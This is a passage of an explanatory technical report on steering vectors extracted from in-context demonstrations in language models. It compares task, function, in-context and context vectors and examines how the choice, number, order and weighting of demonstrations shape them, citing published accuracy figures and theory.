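# How the choice, number and correctness of demonstrations affect steering vectors extracted from in-context examples

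## What is a steering vector extracted from demonstrations, and what can vary when it is made?

A large language model can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Given the text "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya →", the model will usually continue with "Nairobi" without being told to name capitals. Each input-output pair in the prompt is a demonstration, and its output ("Paris") is its label. The last input ("Kenya"), which the model has to answer, is the query. The fixed material around the inputs and labels, here the arrows and commas, is the template.

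Since the weights stay the same, whatever the model has learned about the task from the prompt has to be in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading. In 2023, several research groups copied some of these activations, stored them as one vector, and put that vector back into the model while it processed a query with no examples. The model often did the task anyway. Such a vector is a kind of steering vector, which is any vector that researchers put into a model's activations to change its output, a step called injection.

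A stored vector can save computation, because the model has to process a long prompt of examples every time it reads it, whereas using the vector takes almost no computation. It can also help explain how in-context learning works. If one vector can replace ten demonstrations, that suggests the model condenses its examples into a compact summary of the task. For either purpose, the vector has to represent the task rather than the ten particular countries, their order or the arrows between them. Whether it does depends partly on which of several extraction methods was used.

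### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current models, gives each token a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion parameters that turns up throughout this literature, has 28 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer reads the vector at a token position, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the hidden state at layer $\ell$ is

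$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another. A head at the last token assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings in a weighted mix of information from them. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, 448 in all.

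Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Anything the model uses from the demonstrations therefore has to reach the last token, where it predicts the answer, which is why most extraction methods read activations there. A demonstration can also take in information from those before it (contextualisation) but not from those after it, so reordering the demonstrations changes the activations.

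An extraction prompt contains demonstrations and a query, and researchers run a model on it to record the activations. In this report, K is the number of demonstrations in one extraction prompt, and N is the number of extraction prompts used to make one vector. The papers use these letters inconsistently. In Todd and colleagues' formulas, for example, N is the number of demonstrations in a prompt.

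### The task vector

The simplest recipe comes from Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They take K demonstrations $S$ and put a dummy query $x'$ after them, an arbitrary input whose answer nobody wants. For the capitals prompt this could be "Peru →". They run the model and copy the hidden state at the final arrow after layer $L$:

$$\theta = h_L([S, x', \rightarrow])$$

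Then they run the model again on the real query and an arrow, with no demonstrations. At layer $L$, they replace the hidden state at the arrow with $\theta$, then run the remaining layers. They choose $L$ by trying each layer on a development set. The chosen layer is at a similar intermediate depth in all the models they tested.

The dummy query is meant to keep the real query out of the vector. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query, which worked badly, so some query has to be present and some trace of it may remain. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks and found that the vectors were often weak and mixed up with information from the query. In those models, a task vector appeared only if the training prompts had no extra token between input and output, whereas the arrow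 format puts one there. Yang and colleagues suspect that a large pre-trained model uses the meaning of the arrow as an anchor, but that a model trained from scratch has not learned that meaning.

This recipe uses a single hidden state (N = 1). That state depends on the particular demonstrations, their order, their labels, the template and the dummy query, and no averaging reduces the effect of any of them.

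### The function vector

Todd and colleagues first tried a vector similar to the task vector. They averaged the hidden state at the last token over a set of antonym prompts and added the average to GPT-J's residual stream at layer 12 while the model processed a single word. The model produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task information and left out the rest of the hidden state.

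They start by running N = 100 extraction prompts for a task $t$, each with K = 10 demonstrations and a query, and average each head's output at the last token:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{\ell j}(p_i)$$

Next they choose the heads. They take prompts in which the labels have been shuffled among the inputs, so that France may be paired with Tokyo and the model has little to infer the task from. In such a prompt $\tilde p$ they replace the output of one head with its average from the clean prompts, and record how much the probability of the right answer $y$ goes up:

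$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. They average it over 25 shuffled prompts per task and over all the tasks, 18 of them for GPT-J, and keep the heads with the highest scores. This set $\mathcal{A}$ has ten heads for GPT-J, 20 for Llama 2 (7B) and 100 for Llama 2 (70B). The function vector is the sum of their mean outputs:

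$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The function vector $v_t$ is added to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers, whereas a task vector replaces the hidden state.

Demonstrations thus affect a function vector through both the choice of heads and the means. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) treats the two as separate parts of a pipeline. Its experiments use 60 input-output pairs per task, split three times into 20 for extraction and 40 for testing. For Todd and colleagues' method, the heads come from a single sweep per task and stay fixed across the splits. Redrawing the demonstrations in that set-up changes only the means, so it would understate how much the whole method depends on the demonstrations.

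Todd and colleagues also filter their prompts and tasks. They keep an extraction prompt only if the model gives the correct answer to its query the highest probability, and they use a task to rank the heads only if the model's accuracy with ten demonstrations beats always guessing the most common label. This is reasonable for studying how successful in-context learning works inside the model, but it tends to leave misleading sets of demonstrations out of the mean. Because the published vectors come from demonstrations that worked, they will probably look less sensitive to the choice of demonstrations than vectors from an unfiltered sample would.

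*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) defines a function vector for each prompt as the sum of the selected heads' outputs on that prompt, without averaging across prompts. For a fixed set of heads, the usual function vector is exactly the mean of N of these per-prompt vectors, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means. The model processes each prompt separately, so a demonstration can interact only with the others among the K in its prompt.

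Later papers also use the name "function vector" for other constructions. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) follows the same steps with eight demonstrations per prompt and 100 heads for Llama 2 (7B), where Todd and colleagues used 20 heads. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses the name for the mean hidden state over 15 prompts with correct demonstrations minus the mean over 15 prompts without any, a calculation that involves no heads. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses one name for both task vectors and function vectors. A result about "function vectors" may therefore concern any of these objects, so it helps to check which one each paper uses before comparing results.

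### The in-context vector

Liu, Ye and colleagues proposed the in-context vector in 2023 with a different use in mind, changes of style and behaviour such as making a rude sentence polite. Their demonstrations are pairs of texts $(x_i, y_i)$, the rude version and the polite one. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, re-implemented the method. For each pair one takes the difference between the activations on the two texts, and then the principal direction of those differences:

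$$\Delta_i = h(y_i) - h(x_i), \qquad v = \text{first principal component of } \{\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n\}$$

The first principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Brumley and colleagues multiply the result by a strength that the user chooses and add it to the residual stream at every layer and token position. For each task, they tried different strengths and numbers of pairs and reported the best vector.

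A simple alternative is to average the differences. *Dialz* (2025), a software toolkit for steering vectors, offers both methods and uses the principal component by default. The two methods can produce different vectors because a few pairs with unusually large differences can dominate a principal component, while the average gives each pair the same weight.

The order of the demonstrations cannot matter in this recipe, because a set of differences has no order, but the way each pair is written does. For the task of capitalising a word, Brumley and colleagues first followed the original format on Llama 2-Chat (7B) and got 25.9% accuracy, slightly below the 28.8% the model reached with no vector. They then rewrote each pair as the same question with two answers, a random string in the negative text and the right answer in the positive one. Accuracy rose to 66.5%, compared with 97.1% for a function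 vector. So the user has to decide what counts as the opposite of a demonstration, which neither the task vector nor the function vector requires.

### The context vector

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, do away with the shared prompt. They run the model on each demonstration by itself, input and label in their template, and collect two things at its last token in every layer: the combined output of the attention heads, $a_{i,\ell}$, and the output of the feed-forward network, $m_{i,\ell}$. Then they take the arithmetic mean over the demonstrations:

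$$\bar a_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i,\ell}, \qquad \bar m_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_{i,\ell}$$

At injection they blend these means into the query's own activations, at every layer and every token:

$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + (\lambda^a_\ell\,\bar a_\ell + \beta^a_\ell\, a_\ell) + (\lambda^m_\ell\,\bar m_\ell + \beta^m_\ell\, m_\ell)$$

In this formula, $r_\ell$ is the residual stream of the query, and the $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are four adjustable numbers per layer. Li and colleagues fit these numbers by gradient descent to make the correct labels of the same demonstrations more probable. This calibration makes the context vector method a mix of extraction and training. It also uses the labels twice, as text that the model reads and as targets for the fit.

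Li and colleagues chose a mean because it does not depend on the order of its terms. Each demonstration is in its own prompt, so none can influence how the model represents another. In the notation above, K is one and N is the number of demonstrations, normally five per class, so a news-topic task with four classes takes twenty short runs.

### What "more examples" means

| Recipe | What one run contains | How demonstrations combine | Can order change the vector? | Query in the run |
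|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | K demonstrations | Inside the model, through attention | Yes | A dummy |
| Function vector | K demonstrations, repeated for N prompts | Inside the model within a prompt, then a mean over prompts | Yes, within each prompt | One per prompt |
| In-context vector | One text of a pair | First principal component of the differences | No | None |
| Context vector | One demonstration | Arithmetic mean | No | None |

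A set of 100 countries and their capitals can be arranged as one prompt with 100 demonstrations, ten prompts with ten each, or a hundred prompts with one each. These arrangements produce different vectors from the same data. In the single long prompt, the model processes each demonstration after the first in the context of the earlier ones, and the attention heads at the last token have to spread their attention over all hundred. In the hundred short prompts, the demonstrations don't interact and are combined only by averaging the vectors from each prompt.

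Raising the number of demonstrations per prompt, K, from 10 to 20 changes every activation that goes into the mean, whereas raising the number of prompts, N, from 100 to 200 leaves the first 100 per-prompt vectors unchanged and only makes the average less noisy. N prompts with K demonstrations each rarely contain N × K different examples, because the demonstrations come from a finite pool. If the pool holds 20 pairs, 100 prompts with 10 demonstrations each will use each pair about 50 times, and adding prompts will only add new arrangements of the same pairs.

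N can also count prompts whose vectors are kept separate. Yang and colleagues use N = 50 prompts per task by default, extract one vector from each prompt, and average the resulting errors to decide which layer to read from. Their vectors are therefore not smoothed by averaging across prompts, as a function vector is.

### Change in direction and change in effect

One can test whether a steering vector is sensitive to its demonstrations by comparing the vectors extracted from different sets of demonstrations, or by comparing how the model behaves when each vector is applied.

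For the vectors themselves the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. A high value doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors represent similar tasks, because activations from similar prompts may have a lot in common that is unrelated to the task. For example, $u = (10, 1)$ and $v = (10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if the first coordinate reflects the template and the second reflects the task, they represent opposite tasks. Subtracting a baseline first, as *Steerable but Not Decodable* does using prompts without demonstrations, removes some of this common part.

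For the effect, the usual measure is injection accuracy: the share of queries that the model answers correctly when it gets the vector and no valid demonstrations. For M test queries,

$$\text{Acc}(v) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i(v) = y_i]$$

where $\hat y_i(v)$ is the model's top answer to query $i$ after injection. Only the top answer counts, so a vector can get noticeably weaker without losing any accuracy, provided the right answer stays just ahead. The injection settings matter too. Todd and colleagues fix the layer in advance for their main results. Wang and colleagues try many layers and many scaling factors and report the best accuracy. If other demonstrations merely shift the best layer or the best scale, a fixed setting will register a loss of accuracy and a search will not.

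Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a finer measure of effect. They compare the model's whole distribution over the possible labels in two conditions, with the demonstrations $Z$ in the prompt and with the vector in their place:

$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{icl}}(\cdot \mid x, Z)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{tv}}(\cdot \mid x, v)\big)\big]$$

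$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Kwon and colleagues computed it for four extraction methods, including task vectors, function vectors and context vectors, on two recent models and four classification benchmarks, with 20 random draws of 30 demonstrations. Smaller divergence correlated with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations exceeded 0.6 in absolute value. The measure needs no correct answers for the test queries, but it uses the prompt itself as the reference, so a vector that faithfully reproduces the errors of a bad set of demonstrations will score well.

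Direction and effect tend to be related, at least across methods. *LIVE* (2024), a study of visual question answering, measured how much and in what direction 32 demonstrations shift the model's representation of its answer, and did the same for each kind of vector. The methods whose shift was closer in angle to the one caused by the demonstrations were also more accurate. However, this comparison is between methods, and it concerns the direction of the change in the model's state, not the direction of the injected vector. It doesn't show how far two vectors from different demonstrations can diverge before the model's answers change.

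### The first accuracy figures

In 2023, Hendel and colleagues tested task vectors on 18 simple tasks in seven open models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters. With a task vector, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations in the prompt. With neither, their accuracy was 10–20%. For countries and capitals, LLaMA 7B scored 0.28 with the bare query, 0.80 with demonstrations and 0.82 with the task vector. Results varied widely across tasks and models. GPT-J did better with the vector than with demonstrations at naming the next letter of the alphabet (1.00 against 0.86), while Pythia 2.8B's score for translating English to Spanish fell from 0.76 with demonstrations to 0.26 with the vector.

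Todd and colleagues measured accuracy averaged over six tasks. On queries without demonstrations, adding a function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and that of Llama 2 (70B) from 8.2% to 83.8%. Adding the averaged hidden state to GPT-J at the same layer gave only 9.5%, which is the main argument for selecting heads. On prompts with shuffled labels, which still show the template and the possible outputs, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%.

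These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the recipes because they have different denominators. Todd and colleagues count only test queries that the model gets right with ten demonstrations in its prompt, so their percentages are shares of what the model could already do in context. They report similar results without this restriction on test queries, but that check does not address their filter on extraction prompts. On country to capital, GPT-J scores 83.2% with a function vector and 72% with Hendel and colleagues' task vector. But GPT-J got only 80% of Hendel and colleagues' queries right with demonstrations, so the task vector reached 90% of that accuracy. This does not prove the task vector better, because the two data sets and templates also differ.

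Comparing methods within one study is safer than comparing them across studies. Li and colleagues tested three of the methods on nine text-classification tasks with Llama 2 (7B). The average score was 58.1% with neither demonstrations nor a vector, and 76.4% with demonstrations in the prompt. The context vector scored 75.1%, the task vector 66.2% and an adapted in-context vector 64.4%, though the context vector was their own method and the only one of the three with calibrated weights. Brumley and colleagues compared the other two families and found that function vectors were better at antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalisation, while in-context vectors were better at detoxifying sentences and changing their sentiment.

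The choice of model can matter more than the extraction method. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors and task vectors identify similar representations, but could not get function vectors to work on queries without demonstrations in Google's Gemma 3 models. Wang and colleagues obtained usable function vectors from the older Gemma 2.

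## How do single demonstrations combine into one vector?

A function vector is a mean over extraction prompts, so each prompt has the same weight. Within a prompt, the weights of the demonstrations can differ. Attention at the last token combines information from all K demonstrations, and each demonstration can change how the model represents the ones after it. If a few demonstrations dominate, a vector extracted from ten-demonstration prompts may in effect depend on only three demonstrations per prompt.

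Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced how information travels from the demonstrations to the answer in Gemma 2 (2B), a small open model. They let information pass only between chosen positions in the prompt, and everywhere else they substituted activations from a prompt of random words. In the simplest version, information could pass only from each input to its own label, and from the labels and the query to the last token. The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capitals. Adding connections between demonstrations, mostly from each one to its neighbour, raised this to at least 90% of the model's accuracy on every task with ten demonstrations in the prompt.

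The model thus seems to work in two stages. In the lower layers, it adds information from earlier demonstrations to its representations of later ones (contextualisation). In the middle and upper layers, attention heads at the last token combine these representations (aggregation). The heads that make up a function vector mostly do aggregation.

Bakalova and colleagues also changed the information the last token receives from the labels. The model still did the task when they put in activations from other valid demonstrations of the same task, but it mostly failed when the activations came from random inputs or labels. So on these five tasks, which are easy for the model, the last token seems to collect information about the task and very little about the particular words. This is encouraging for extracting a vector that doesn't depend on its examples, although the vector can change a fair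 amount while accuracy stays the same.

### The weighted sum

Wang and colleagues asked whether aggregation is close to plain addition. They start from the per-prompt function vector $v(p)$, the sum of the selected heads' outputs at the last token of prompt $p$. Then they run the same prompt again with attention blocked, so that the last token can see only demonstration $i$ and the query, and extract a vector $v_i(p)$ in the same way. After doing this for each of the K demonstrations, they try to rebuild the whole from its parts:

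$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, v_i(p)$$

They fit the weights by least squares over a batch of B prompts at once, with a small penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, v_i(p_b) - v(p_b)\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

Every prompt in the batch uses the same K weights, so $w_3$ applies to the third position, whichever demonstration is there.

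The rebuilt vector closely matches the real one. In Gemma 2 (2B), their mean cosine similarity was at least 0.925 and the mean R² (the share of the variation that the fit accounts for) was at least 0.875, both in the normal model and in an "uncontextualised" version where the demonstrations cannot attend to each other.

This result was not guaranteed, even though an attention head's output is by definition a weighted sum. The head's weights change from prompt to prompt, and blocking all but one demonstration changes them again, so a single set of weights per position could easily have failed. Wang and colleagues also ran two control fits. The cosine similarity fell to almost zero when they scrambled the coordinates of the $v_i$, but only to about 0.80–0.85, with an R² of about 0.70–0.80, when they used $v_i$ from the wrong prompts.

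The wrong-prompt control is the more informative one for choosing demonstrations. Vectors from entirely different examples of a task rebuild most of the function vector, so most of it doesn't depend on which examples the prompt contains. That common part may reflect the template as well as the task, since the prompts share both.

When injected into queries without demonstrations, the rebuilt vector also recovers most of the real vector's accuracy for prompts of three and five demonstrations. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two Gemma models, its injection accuracy was between 82% and 112% of the real vector's. The 112% came from the capitals task in Gemma 2 (9B), which had the worst geometric fit of the set (cosine similarity 0.85), so whatever the fit missed was not needed to name capitals.

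This evidence covers a narrow range of tasks and models. Wang and colleagues used ten tasks that map a word or short phrase to another, which they call toy tasks, in six Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Most of the detailed results come from the 2B model. The demonstrations of a long reasoning task may not add up in the same way.

### How attention sets the weights

An attention head at the last token computes a vector called the attention query, which is unrelated to the query at the end of the prompt. Every earlier token $j$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $u_j$. The better a key matches the attention query $q$, the more of that token's value the head brings in:

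$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} \propto \sum_j \alpha_j u_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The $\alpha_j$ sum to one, so a demonstration can gain attention only if another part of the prompt loses some.

When ordinary demonstrations cannot attend to each other, the function-vector heads attend more to the later ones. Contextualisation, which lets demonstrations attend to each other as in the normal model, weakens this recency bias, especially in longer prompts. With ten country–capital pairs, numbered from 1, the average position of the attention is 5.98 without contextualisation and 5.44 with it. Even attention would give 5.5, so the normal model shows no recency bias at this length. With three pairs, the average only falls from 2.18 to 2.16, where even attention would give 2. The section on order covers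 whether recency also affects accuracy.

The fitted weights for prompts with five demonstrations show a similar change:

| Task | Demonstrations isolated | Demonstrations interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.16, 0.20, 0.21, 0.25, 0.31 | 0.17, 0.36, 0.23, 0.19, 0.18 |
| Present to past tense | 0.12, 0.16, 0.20, 0.25, 0.42 | 0.16, 0.32, 0.24, 0.28, 0.24 |
| Present to past, only the 2nd and 4th unambiguous | 0.10, 0.21, 0.16, 0.32, 0.35 | 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50, −0.01 |

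In the two ordinary tasks, the heaviest weight moves from the last demonstration to the second. It isn't clear why, and attention has no comparable peak at the second demonstration. The individual weights are probably less reliable than the overall fit, because the $v_i$ for one task resemble each other, and a regression can shift weight between similar vectors without fitting much worse.

The third row comes from prompts that Wang and colleagues built with roughly two ambiguous demonstrations for each unambiguous one. In a past-tense task, "make → made" is unambiguous, while "let → let" could also be an example of copying. For similar prompts in other tasks, the ambiguous demonstrations used English words spelled the same in French ("menu → menu"), Chinese characters that simplification left unchanged, and names that already have a capital letter.

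Even in isolation, the unambiguous demonstrations get more attention than the ambiguous ones. This preference comes from the demonstrations' keys. When Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of the ambiguous demonstrations with keys from unambiguous ones, the preference disappeared and attention again depended mainly on position.

Contextualisation makes the preference for unambiguous demonstrations much stronger. In the past-tense task with ten demonstrations, the three unambiguous ones got 32% of the attention when the demonstrations were isolated, barely more than the 30% expected from an even split. When information could pass between demonstrations, the three got 61%, or about 20% each, compared with under 6% for each ambiguous one. So the model seems to give the least weight to the least informative demonstrations, and to need comparison with the others to do this well.

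Wang and colleagues also prove that an idealised model should behave like this. Their model has one attention layer and two possible tasks, and the training objective penalises large vectors and abrupt changes in output. In any optimal solution that does better than chance, all unambiguous demonstrations of a task have the same vector, and ambiguous ones get no attention if the prompt also has an unambiguous one. Swapping one unambiguous demonstration for another of the same task would then not change the combined vector. Gemma only partly matches this result, since the seven ambiguous verbs still get 39% of its attention.

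### Routing and content

Contextualisation could improve a function vector in two ways. It could change how much attention each demonstration gets, which depends on attention queries and keys (routing). Or it could change what the heads copy from each demonstration, which depends on the values (content). Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking queries and keys from one run and values from another, with or without contextualisation in each case. If $F(r, c)$ is the best injection accuracy of the resulting vector, where 1 means that routing or content is contextualised and 0 that it isn't, the contribution of routing is

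$$\phi_{\text{routing}} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

The formula for content is the same with the roles reversed, and the two contributions add up to the total gain. Suppose accuracy is 40% with neither routing nor content contextualised, 60% with only routing contextualised, 45% with only content contextualised, and 70% with both. Then routing contributes (20 + 25)/2 = 22.5 points and content contributes (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5 points.

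On ambiguous prompts, routing contributed at least five points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt design. Content did so in 56, and routing did too in all but three of those. On ordinary prompts, neither reached five points in 48 of 90 combinations, so contextualisation often makes little difference there. Content also had an erratic effect and sometimes made the vector worse.

On most ambiguous tasks, the routing signal comes from the demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the last token's attention query after replacing all the demonstrations with ones from an unrelated task, attention shifted towards the ambiguous demonstrations. Replacing the prompt's final input mostly lowered the total attention to the demonstrations and had little effect on how the heads divided it among them. Capitalisation was the exception, with the roles of the demonstrations and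 the final input reversed.

### Replacing one demonstration

A made-up case shows how the choice of examples affects the weighted sum. A prompt has three demonstrations with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Each $v_i$ has two coordinates, the first for the task and the second for whatever is peculiar to that example. If $v_1 = (4, 1)$, $v_2 = (4, -1)$ and $v_3 = (4, 2)$, the function vector is (4.0, 0.9).

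| Third demonstration | Weights | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (4, 2) | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | (4.0, 0.9) |
| Another unambiguous one, (4, −2) | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | (4.0, −1.1) |
| An ambiguous one, (1, 0) | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | (2.5, −0.1) |
| The same ambiguous one, with attention moved away from it | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | (3.7, −0.1) |

If the weights stay the same, replacing demonstration $i$ changes the vector by $w_i(v_i' - v_i)$. The swap in the second row doesn't change the task coordinate, but the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is only 0.88. An equally large change to the first demonstration, from (4, 1) to (4, −3), would give a combined vector of (4.0, 0.1). The cosine similarity would be higher, at 0.98, because the first position has less than half the weight of the one swapped in the second row.

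The ambiguous replacement lowers the task coordinate more, from 4.0 to 2.5. If the heads then shift their attention to the other two demonstrations, the coordinate recovers to 3.7. This might partly explain why in-context learning tolerates some bad examples. A later section covers wrong labels, which are a separate problem.

Real prompts are more complicated than this in two ways. In a normal run, replacing the first demonstration also changes $v_2$ and $v_3$, because the later demonstrations attend to the first. A particular swap can also change the weights, which the regression cannot capture because it fits one weight per position for the whole batch. It recovers the weights in ambiguous prompts only because the unambiguous demonstrations are always in the same positions.

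### The vector as one representative demonstration

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also arrive at a weighted sum in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, but by a different approach. They conjecture that an injected task vector acts like one extra demonstration that combines the original ones. They called this the linear combination conjecture in 2025 and "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" in the version published at ICLR in 2026.

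The derivation uses a simplified transformer without the softmax in its attention. Each task is a matrix $W$, and each demonstration is a pair of vectors with $y_i = W x_i$. Earlier theoretical work had shown that one layer of such a model can answer a new input by forming a rough estimate of the matrix from the demonstrations:

$$\hat W \propto \sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i x_i^\top$$

Dong and colleagues put an empty token between each input and output to play the part of the arrow. They show that the training objective has solutions in which the first layer joins each input to its output and also fills each arrow token with a weighted sum over all the demonstrations. Up to scaling, the arrow then holds the pair

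$$x_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

This pairs a blended input with a blended output, so it has the form of a demonstration. The proof shows that such solutions exist but doesn't show that training must reach one. However, the weights of the small trained models closely matched the predicted pattern.

Injecting this vector at the arrow after a new query, in a prompt without demonstrations, gives the model only one pair to learn from, so its estimate becomes $\hat W \propto y_{\text{tv}}\, x_{\text{tv}}^\top$. This matrix has rank one, so it maps every input to a multiple of $y_{\text{tv}}$.

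A matrix like that can swap two vectors $x$ and $y$ only if $y$ equals $x$ or $-x$. If it sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$, both results are multiples of $y_{\text{tv}}$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice then gives $x = c^2 x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

This predicts that task vectors will fail on tasks that run in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C", where the model has to change the case of any letter it gets. Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama 7B with ten demonstrations. The table has the accuracy with the demonstrations in the prompt first, and with the task vector second:

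| Task | One direction | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| Present to gerund | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| English to French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| Antonyms | | 0.83 / 0.73 |
| Copying a letter | | 1.00 / 0.98 |

Letter case is the clearest test, because the model still gets every answer right with the prompt. With the vector, it finds the right letter but gets the case right only about half the time. On several of the other mixed tasks, the model does badly with the prompt too, so only part of the drop is due to the vector. The vector still works for copying and antonyms, as the theory predicts if the model represents a word's antonym as the negative of that word, which is a strong assumption for pairs like "happy" and "sad".

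Taken literally, the theory also predicts that a task vector will fail at capitalisation alone, because a rank-one matrix cannot map 26 lower-case letters to 26 different capitals. Yet the task vector does this with 91% accuracy. The most likely explanation is that Llama can already capitalise, and the vector only has to indicate which existing operation to use. If so, the mixed task fails because one vector has to indicate two operations and does not indicate which to use for a given letter. The weighted sum of Wang and colleagues would lead to the same failure, since it would blend contributions from "a → A" with contributions from "B → b".

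The phrase "one demonstration" also understates the vector's effect, because a blend of ten examples seems to be much more useful than one of them picked at random. On Llama 13B, a task vector from ten demonstrations scored 85% on linguistic tasks with no demonstrations in the prompt, while a prompt with one real demonstration scored 56%. For translation, the scores were 74% and 58%. The two were about equal only on factual knowledge, at 69% and 70%.

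### Where the two accounts agree and conflict

In both accounts, the demonstrations combine roughly by weighted addition, and later ones get more weight unless another factor changes the weights. When Dong and colleagues altered one demonstration at a time, the task vector changed more if the altered demonstration came later, as their theory predicts for models that process text from left to right.

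Accounts differ on what determines each demonstration's weight in the blend. In the simplified theory, the weights depend only on position. In a related family of theoretical models, attention goes to the demonstrations whose inputs resemble the query. Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads give more weight to the demonstrations that best identify the task, which matches neither theory. If the weights depended only on position, a prompt ending in three ambiguous examples would give a poor vector, whereas attention based on content can partly compensate for those examples.

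The two groups also measured different objects. Wang and colleagues' weighted sum holds for the outputs of 20 to 70 selected heads, and they leave open how later layers use the vector. Dong and colleagues' conjecture is about the whole hidden state and specifies how later layers use it. The weighted sum could therefore be right even if the conjecture is wrong.

*Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026) provides some evidence against the second. Jhingran tested inflection tasks from the same suite on two versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Extracted task vectors scored no more than 10% on any task, even when the task ran in only one direction, where Llama 7B had done well. But when Jhingran trained a fixed vector for each task instead of extracting it, the smaller version scored 57% on present to gerund and 82% on gerund to present. A fixed vector can evidently make the model perform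 these tasks, so the extracted vectors must have failed largely because of the extraction or the weakness of the model.

The result was reversed for antonyms, where the trained vector reached 42%, against 70% for ten demonstrations in the prompt. Jhingran suggests that a model has to memorise antonym pairs, with no general rule for a vector to trigger. The gap is a reason to doubt that antonyms are an easy special case, but not enough to reject the idea, since the study has one author and covers only two old models from one family.

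Jhingran also trained a small network that computes a new vector for every query from a summary of the demonstrations' hidden states. The network scored 83% on gerunds, about the same as the prompt (82%). It scored 6% or less when given the summary of a different task, and almost nothing on a task missing from its training. The demonstrations selected an operation the system had already learned, much as the one-way results on Llama suggest.

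### Tasks that one vector may not carry

Naming a capital takes one demonstration to identify the task and one word to answer it, but many tasks need more demonstrations and longer answers. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), a single demonstration raised accuracy on a knowledge task from zero to 70%, while a categorisation task needed more than seven demonstrations to pass 80%. When the demonstrations jointly define the categories, blending them into one vector may lose the differences that separate those categories.

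The broadest test is by Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*. They took 3,096 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and used other language models to generate at least 30 examples for each. They then extracted task vectors from Llama 3 (8B) using seven demonstrations per prompt, and used a language model to grade the resulting answers from 0 to 10. Even at the best layer, the average correctness score was below 3.

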